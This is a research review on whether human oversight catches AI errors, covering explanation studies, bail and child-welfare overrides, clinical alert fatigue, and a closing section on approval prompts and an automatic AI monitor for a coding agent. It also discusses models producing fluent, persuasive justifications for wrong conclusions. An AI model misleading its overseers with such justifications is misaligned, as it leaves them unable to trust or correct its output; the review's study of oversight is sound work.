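None of these explanations clearly helped people reject wrong advice. The changes in the right-hand column range from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 4.0, and all of them could be due to chance. The arguments for and against look best, because people who saw them accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But each group in that experiment judged only about 100 wrong answers, which is too few to rule out chance as the cause of a 7-point difference.

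The results in the middle column are more encouraging. Explanations of car prices made people accept more correct advice, an increase unlikely to be due to chance, and the reasoning trace had a larger effect in a smaller study. On this evidence, language-model explanations reduce under-reliance more than over-reliance. They are useful to an agency whose analysts ignore a good tool, but do almost nothing for one that relies on its analysts to stop the tool's errors.

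Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, which is harsher than their figures support. The claim may hold for one-sided arguments, although these raised acceptance of correct answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones. It does not hold for traces, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and lower in every group that got an explanation, including 41.9% in the group that saw the trace.

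Explanations raised overall accuracy in the car-price study by about 3 percentage points. Most of this gain came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. If explanations changed acceptance in the same way with a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once the AI was right only about a third of the time. Even the group with the most information made the right decision in only 66.9% of cases, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

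People accepted wrong advice far less often in the fact-checking study than in the car-price study, even without explanations. One likely reason is that they could use the documents to tell that a verdict was wrong, but couldn't determine a car's value from photographs. Another is that asking for more research is an easier way to reject advice than committing to the opposite answer. Differences in how people can reject advice may therefore affect comparisons of catch rates between studies.

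#### Accuracy can rise while some right answers turn wrong

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that sounds much better. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience were given questions from the US medical licensing exam. They answered, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

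This doesn't show that the explanations helped. No participant saw a model's answer without its analysis, so the gain could have come from the answers alone. The models were right in 65.0% of these cases, so participants would have done better on average by copying them.

Some participants also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. This happened in 2.81% of all cases on average across the models, ranging from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model. Among people who began with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so even when the model was right. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed no treatment, but changed the answer after reading in the analysis that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss.

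Conversely, 17.4% of the people who began with a wrong answer moved to the right one after reading an analysis by a model that was itself wrong. An analysis can apparently contain facts that help a reader reach a better conclusion than the model did. This supports treating the analysis as evidence to weigh, although some of those people may simply have guessed better the second time.

#### Asking the system questions

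A written explanation may fail because it doesn't answer the analyst's question, and one remedy is to let people ask. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's prediction and could explore the reasons for it. Some used a dashboard and others a chat interface, but both offered the same kinds of explanation, including feature weights and contrasts.

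People who used the chat interface trusted the system more and understood it somewhat better, but both groups clearly over-relied on it. Over-reliance got worse when a language model ran the conversation. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who explore a system's reasons think they understand it better than they do. If so, an analyst who has questioned an agent for ten minutes may be more confident in its conclusion without having tested it.

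### Why people accept a wrong answer with good reasons

#### Fluency looks like competence

A clear explanation is often a sign that a colleague knows the subject, but it is a much weaker sign with a language model, which can write clearly about something it has got wrong. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, calls the result a "fluency trap", in which smooth presentation raises trust without improving decisions.

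In the exam-problem study, participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not. Yet the published rates imply that 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, against 56% of those with unhelpful ones. Finding a trace unhelpful was therefore only weak evidence that the answer was wrong, but participants treated it as strong evidence. However, they rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

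They rated the one-sided argument highest, finding it helpful 83.0% of the time. A different model wrote that argument after the first model had answered, so it could not have shown them how the first model reached its answer.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which format helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms on correct solutions, and they combined high trust with little willingness to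 check. An agency that chose its explanations by asking analysts which they liked could easily pick a format that makes errors harder to find.

#### A wrong answer gets as good a defence as a right one

A model asked to justify the conclusion that some crates contain drone engines will do so even if they contain tractor parts. Its explanation will make the conclusion more persuasive whether it is true or false, unless justifying the false conclusion forces the model to write something the reader can recognise as false.

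Even when the reasoning does contain a flaw, people may not notice it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with errors in them and found that those who agreed with the model and trusted it more were less likely to notice the errors. People were poor at noticing missing steps, possibly because readers supply what a writer leaves out. Explanations may therefore do little to expose errors of omission. If an agent never mentions the farm supplier's order for tractor parts, for example, its argument may still seem complete.

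*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found a related mismatch between the features of an explanation that people trusted and the features that predicted a correct answer. Training could in principle teach people to look for the predictive features, if someone has identified them for the system in question.

People overrate agreement between an AI's verdicts as a sign that its advice is right. Some participants in the car-price study saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, as well as the overall recommendation. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement did not make the overall recommendation more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen cases so that it was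 right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Showing conflicting verdicts made almost no difference.

The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* behaved similarly. When they had the right answer, wrong AI advice misled them only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed. Both findings matter for systems that divide a task among several specialised agents. An analyst who sees the imagery agent and the customs agent both conclude "drone engines" may count this as two independent sources, even if both agents run on the same model and share its mistakes.

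#### Reading the explanation replaces checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check an AI's answer when checking is worth the effort. The maze results fit this account, as does another of their experiments, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. But a written explanation can make people less likely to check the evidence, because the explanation is easier to read.

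In the fact-checking study, 83% of people without a written explanation opened all of the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues did not find that this made people accept significantly more wrong verdicts, and some participants used the documents to spot flaws in the explanation. But each claim had only two short documents, one click away. An analyst with sixty documents and a good summary has more reason to read only the summary.

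Explanations can also direct attention to the wrong thing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people who could see how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, because they were studying the model's reasoning instead of the case. In a study by Chen and colleagues, participants talked aloud as they worked. When the software highlighted words in a biography, one participant complained that the colours made them "think less", and another scanned the highlighted words instead of reading the text. Participants shown feature weights were also more willing to call their own hunch weak and defer to the AI, even on cases they had earlier got right alone.

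### Where explanations do help

In both successful cases, the explanation gave people a way to discover that the answer was wrong without having to judge how convincing an argument was. In the mazes, the clue was a line through a wall, and in Chen and colleagues' study, it was a pair of similar cases that the AI had misjudged.

In one study described by Samu and colleagues, people checked whether software had correctly aligned medical images. Coloured overlays showing which areas the AI had relied on improved their precision without adding to their workload. In another, people assessed damage after disasters, and explanations of what caused the damage helped them reject wrong predictions, but only when the AI had located the damage accurately. In both tasks, people could compare the explanation directly with the picture. The heat maps in the hospital study did not have these benefits, perhaps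 because a highlighted area of a chest X-ray doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

Groups may also make better use of explanations than individuals do. In a mushroom-classification study in the same review, explanations helped teams avoid following wrong advice and improved their final accuracy, perhaps because one member who spots a flaw can keep the group from accepting the advice. The teams took longer, and they rejected as much correct advice as before.

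For language models, sources and visible inconsistencies look more promising than further explanation. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People may not have read the sources, though. Warren and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study with links clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Some people may have judged an answer by whether its sources looked respectable, which could mislead them when an agent cites good documents for claims they don't support.

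Putting the documents in the same window helped people consult them. In the fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. People named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than the explanation, the verdict or the model's stated certainty. But they did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so some participants judged reliability by whether a document included statistics.

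For the drone-engine case, these results support having the agent open the packing list at the relevant line and show similar shipments that inspectors have opened, including those the agent got wrong. They give little support to adding another paragraph on why the crates probably contain engines.

### What would settle the question

Hardly anyone in the 2026 experiments does an analyst's job. The participants were car buyers, crowdworkers, high-school graduates and people who reported medical training but at first answered fewer than half of the exam questions correctly. Working analysts may know enough to spot a bad argument. They may also have less time and, unlike crowdworkers, will have to defend the result. A trial in an agency would need analysts doing their own kind of work, some with recommendations alone and others with the same recommendations plus explanations. A third group could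 receive text of the same length with no useful information, to show whether people respond to the reasons given or only to the fact that reasons are given.

The advice in these studies was also wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate, between 20% and 50% of the time in most of them. Researchers use such high error rates because they can then test responses to wrong advice with fewer cases. Suppose an explanation lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 50%. A trial needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. That takes 770 cases per group if half of the advice is wrong, and 7,700 if 5% is wrong. With 20 analysts per group, 7,700 cases is 385 each, and the trial would need somewhat more because decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other. A half-hour online experiment can't do this, but an agency whose analysts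 already review an agent's output could do it in a few months.

Analysts can detect some errors from the material on the screen, but nobody could detect others that way, and researchers would also need to analyze the two kinds separately. The mazes contained only detectable errors. The errors in the exam problems were close to undetectable, since Palod and colleagues picked participants who probably couldn't check the answers. Pooling the two kinds makes a useful explanation look weak, because explanations can only help with detectable errors. A trial could include both, for example a mistranslation with the original text attached and a forged packing list that looks genuine. If Fok and Weld are right about verification, explanations should lower acceptance of the mistranslation and leave acceptance of the forgery unchanged. If acceptance of both fell equally, the explanations would probably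 just be making analysts more suspicious, and acceptance of correct advice should have fallen too.

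## Do human overrides improve decisions?

Whether overrides improve decisions depends partly on what a person working with an AI is compared against. Researchers use three different baselines, which readers often confuse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds.

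| Share correct | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over the person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Gain over the AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

A company selling the hotel-review tool could truthfully advertise a 14-point improvement over people working alone, although its customers would get better results by letting the AI decide alone. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Comparing their joint results with the AI's shows whether the person's overrides help. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with the person alone shows whether the tool is worth having.

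### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

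The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, combining people and AI produced a gain (*g* = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. An analyst who approves an assessment is making a decision, while rewriting a draft is closer to creation, so the average loss may apply more to approval gates than to editing.

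The effect also depended on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, as in the bird example. A stronger AI also leaves fewer errors for a person to correct, which probably contributes to the difference.

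Most of those systems were older classifiers, so the findings might not have held for language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find studies, extract results and update the averages. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

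The two confidence intervals overlap, so the combination has not necessarily got worse, but newer AI has not removed the loss. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of its models are probably well behind those now in use. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

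Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people made the AI's answers worse.

### Seeing the outcome of only one choice

In most of these experiments, researchers could score every answer. In a working organisation, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Suppose a customs officer overrides the agent's flag on the 60 crates and lets them through unopened. If they contain drone engines, the mistake is never recorded. If the officer had accepted the flag, inspectors would have opened the crates and recorded the contents.

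In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe this as the "selective label" problem. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on release only if a judge releases them. Judges may detain defendants because of something the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo, so researchers cannot safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and criminal record.

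A related difficulty, the "omitted payoff" problem, is that a judge may depart from a risk score for reasons unrelated to risk, such as wanting to deter others at sentencing. A departure from the score is therefore not necessarily a mistaken prediction.

### Bail judges who depart from risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, which reduces the omitted payoff problem.

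The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge might otherwise look unskilled simply for releasing more people. For example, they compared a judge who releases 75% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 75% with the lowest risk scores.

That comparison requires estimating how the whole low-score group would behave if released, because judges detain some of its members. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. If 14% of released defendants misbehave when judges release 80% of the low-score group, and 16% misbehave when judges release 90%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group. If 20% of the defendants that the first judge releases misbehave, that judge has done 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm would have.

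On this measure, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The method assumes that the line predicts well what happens at 100%, but several ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without random assignment, the same records would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

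A randomised trial reflected more favourably on judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between cash bail and release without payment, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

Randomisation partly solves the selective label problem. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, and judges release 700 in each half without payment. Without the recommendations, 560 of the 700 behave and 140 don't, while with them, 580 behave and 120 don't. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released, so releasing 20 more of them means that 20 fewer face cash bail unnecessarily. The recommendations therefore prevent 40 errors, 20 unnecessary cash bail decisions and 20 releases of people who don't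 behave, although nobody knows how many errors remain.

In the trial, the recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Judges agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and in 76% when they could. They still rejected 48% of the cash bail recommendations they saw. The algorithm alone would have tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it.

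The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm at its own, harsher threshold. A tool can rank people well and still recommend too much detention, in which case lenient overrides will help. If most of an agency's useful overrides go in one direction, it should probably move the threshold instead of relying on analysts to correct each case. The studies also used different algorithms in different places, so their results may not apply to other tools.

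### Screeners with faulty scores

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. A software fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a recorded history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with recalculated ones.

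Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and about 30% when it was not. Among the investigated families in this range, social workers later opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the rest. The screeners were evidently finding many of the families whose scores were too low.

Screeners were less good at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled some high-risk reports "mandatory" for investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated a smaller share of the reports that had this label by mistake, but still most of them (57%, compared with 66% of all reports with the label).

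Neither measure of a correct decision is perfect. The recalculated score is still a prediction, and the decision to open a case is another person's judgement, available only for families that somebody investigated. The results also don't show that screeners noticed the fault, because a screener who ignored the score and read the file would have made similar decisions. Screeners did use the score to some extent, though, since they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label after the tool was introduced, up from 58% of comparable reports before.

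De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. The tool's lack of explanations may also have helped, since a neat summary of the wrong inputs might have discouraged screeners from opening the records. The study therefore supports human overrides under fairly good conditions, where people have independent information and the experience to interpret it.

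### Radiologists with accurate predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Because this was an experiment rather than a record of overrides in a hospital, the researchers could score every case, whatever the radiologist decided. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists. This standard is demanding, but all five could be wrong about the same patient.

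The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. Yet on average, seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have a condition, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

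Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes in combining evidence. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based partly on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with a 20% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and sees a shadow that doubles the odds. The probability should rise to 33%. If the AI flags the disease because of the same shadow and the radiologist doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 50% even though there is no new evidence.

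An analyst who finds the mistranslated customs entry suspicious could make the same mistake when the agent also cites it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Learning to defer divides work in a similar way.

### What good overriders do differently

Overrides can help when the expert has relevant information that the system lacks. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate judges' decisions using only the data available to the algorithm. The best judges did better than the model that imitated them, so they were probably using relevant information from outside those data. The others did worse than the model that imitated them, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

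Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar finding by Kleinberg and colleagues. A model that copied judges' general habits did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves because it applied those habits consistently.

The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic study gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings noted by court staff. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which police had arrested someone on pretrial release for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they put much more weight on race and other demographic factors, while the best judges put more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The two groups had a similar number of years of experience, but fewer of the best judges had worked in law enforcement.

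Bias can also affect who benefits from an override. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Kentucky study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, but they found no such pattern among the Allegheny screeners. An agency therefore can't assume that human discretion will make decisions fairer or less fair, and has to check its own overrides by group.

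Even well-informed people may override too often because they want to contribute. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article by psychologists in In-Mind, argues that people responsible for a decision feel uncomfortable merely approving the AI's answer. People also tend to underestimate how accurate AI is and to trust human advice more. These explanations fit the judges better than the people in many laboratory studies, who accepted most of the wrong advice they received.

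The other good reason to override is a visible failure, such as a score based on an empty family history. An expert who has access to the original record and routinely checks it may be able to catch this without special insight.

### Better models leave less room for overrides

On yes-or-no questions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them fall on the AI's errors, which gets much harder to achieve as the AI improves. The table assumes an analyst who catches 60% of the AI's errors.

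| AI accuracy | Share of correct answers the analyst can reject before overrides do harm |
|---|---|
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |

The better analyst in the first worked example caught 60% of errors and rejected 4.4% of correct answers, which raised accuracy when the AI was right 90% of the time. If the AI improves to 99% and the analyst's skill stays the same, the analyst corrects 6 wrong answers in every 1,000 and rejects 44 correct ones, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 95%. This analyst's overrides stop improving accuracy once the AI is right about 93% of the time.

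The rule is less strict when errors do great harm. If releasing a wrong conclusion loses 9 and withholding a right one loses 1, an override is worthwhile if it has more than a one in ten chance of stopping an error. With the 99% accurate AI, the same analyst's overrides would then prevent losses of 54 and cause losses of 44 per 1,000 cases. But if each review uses up 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, reviewing all 1,000 cases uses up 100, so the agency would still do better without a full review.

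An AI that is right 99% of the time on average can still handle some groups of cases badly. Suppose it is right in 99.8% of 980 routine cases but only 60% of 20 unusual ones, perhaps because smugglers have just changed their methods. An analyst with the same skill who reviews only the 20 unusual cases would correct about 5 wrong answers and change at most 1 right answer to a wrong one. This would raise overall accuracy, even though reviewing all 1,000 cases would lower it.

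Analysts may also lose some of their information advantage as agencies give agents more data. Clinical history helped the radiologists in Agarwal's study partly because the AI didn't have it, but a newer system might. Analysts would still have good reason to override an agent when they have a secret liaison report that nobody may load into it, or when its data suddenly develops a fault. The case for overrides therefore depends increasingly on particular kinds of information and failure, and less on people's general accuracy.

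### What an organisation would have to record

Most organisations could count their overrides today, but few of the studies above would have been possible with that count alone. To find out whether its overrides help, an agency would need at least these records for each case:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent's recommendation, confidence and software version | Allows comparison with the agent alone, and between versions |
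| The inputs the agent used | Lets staff recalculate the result if they later find a fault |
| The analyst's own answer before seeing the recommendation, for some cases | Shows what the agent changed |
| The final decision and who made it | Shows which analysts' overrides help |
| The reason for an override, and any information the agent lacked | Separates private information from a hunch |
| The eventual outcome, and how the agency learned it | Shows where outcomes are missing |

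Recorded reasons may be unreliable because people do not always know or admit why they followed advice. Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges 30–40% more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if the defendant later committed a crime. A log would show the same agreement whether the advice persuaded the judge or only offered this protection.

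Records alone won't solve the selective label problem. The customs agency would also have to open a random sample of the shipments its officers cleared, including some that the agent had flagged. It could assign cases to officers at random and hide the agent's recommendation in a random share of them, as in the Wisconsin trial. Hiding the recommendation is easiest to justify where the agency doesn't yet know whether the agent helps.

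The random checks need to be fairly large. Suppose an agency's analysts override 50 of 1,000 conclusions, and the agency finds that 30 of those 50 were wrong, so the overrides raised accuracy. The catch rate, the share of all wrong conclusions that analysts overrode, also depends on how many errors remain among the 950 they approved. If the agency rechecks 95 of these at random and finds 2 errors, its best estimate is 20 missed errors and a catch rate of 60%. But with so few errors found, the true number missed could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 70, which puts the catch rate between 30% and 94%.

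Comparing individual analysts requires even more cases. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average. They could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones did. An agency that wants to give more discretion to the analysts who override best would probably need several years of records, or many planted errors, to identify them.

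## Does human review hold up under volume and routine?

Most experiments on AI advice end after a few dozen cases. A caseworker or police officer may handle that many every week for years, so records from systems in daily use are a better guide to what happens once review becomes routine.

### Scores that officials rarely change

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. It scored 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

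The clerks seem to have accepted the profiling results without trusting them. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override.

The override rate also missed some of what clerks did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. They had some room to do this because, for example, when an unemployed person described the main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options before the algorithm calculated anything.

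Spanish police use a scored questionnaire called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported her partner or former partner will suffer further violence. Women with higher scores get more protection, such as regular patrols near their homes. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain had more than 100,000 active cases, about 85% of them rated low risk, and trains officers to overrule the score when necessary. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study which found that officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time. The government reformed the system in 2025, so current practice may differ.

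In *AI that suggests solutions*, Sanz Gallardo attributes officers' acceptance of VioGén's ratings to work pressure and to anchoring, the tendency to interpret later information in light of the first value one sees. An officer who has just read "low risk" may take a hesitant answer as a sign that there is little to tell, when the woman may be afraid to speak. Sanz Gallardo cites press data on 55 women who were killed after VioGén had rated their risk as low or negligible. Some of those ratings may have been reasonable given what the police knew, and we can't tell from the 95% figure how many of them an attentive officer would have raised.

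### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled published studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

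Many of these dismissals are correct. At one teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. But *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review covering several kinds of alert, found that the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

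Researchers usually blame "alert fatigue", a term that covers two explanations. Clinicians may be overloaded with uninformative alerts, or they may stop noticing any alert they have seen for long enough. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and 4,200 reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall further, so the reminders were a better test of the two explanations.

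For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This supports the overload explanation. It also suggests that an agency could keep analysts' attention longer by removing repetitive alerts, without redesigning the remaining ones every few months.

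### How routine can lead to both

Clerks who accept nearly every profile and doctors who dismiss nearly every alert may both be choosing whatever lets them carry on with their work. In a job centre, accepting the profile completes the file, while changing it takes time and the clerk may have to defend the change. A doctor halfway through a prescription can complete the order by dismissing the alert. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose.

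Past experience reinforces the habit. If 97 of the last 100 alerts were irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses the next one unread will probably be right. A clerk who accepts the next score after 97 sensible ones will probably be right too. Someone who always accepts has 100% over-reliance and no under-reliance, and someone who always dismisses has the reverse. Neither person adds any judgement, because their response doesn't depend on the case.

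An agency can therefore change the override rate without improving review, by making it easier to override or easier to accept. If the Polish system had required a written reason for accepting a profile and none for changing it, clerks would probably have changed many more profiles.

### Coding agents and the approval button

All these systems advise a person who decides. AI coding agents write and run software but stop to ask permission before certain actions, which is closer to the approval gates that designers propose for analysts. Their developers can log every answer to these requests.

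Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Neither rate proves that users were careless, since most requests are for harmless routine commands.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval, which is a better clue. They were evidently willing to refuse when the agent asked about something substantial. A developer who gets one plan and a hundred permission requests in an afternoon may reasonably think the plan deserves more attention, although approving one of the requests could do more damage.

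#### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Each tester did coding work in an environment built for the study and at some point had to approve or refuse one clearly dangerous action. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Nothing dangerous could run.

Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each action, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 actions, or 89%. The published figures give this breakdown:

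| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the check had both reviewed every action, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check would have stopped alone. The testers caught almost nothing that the check missed, so this result doesn't support the hope behind human review that people and machines make different mistakes.

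About 17% of testers who met the dangerous action early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The check's performance did not change. Each tester faced only one dangerous action, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. Still, a refusal rate more than two thirds lower is what one would expect if repeated approval wears down attention.

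Anthropic has an interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, published the study while announcing that automatic approval would become the default, and reports that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more proposed code changes. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. For both reasons, 13.6% is best treated as a rough figure, but it would have to be wrong by a very large margin for the testers to have matched the check.

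#### How good is the automatic check?

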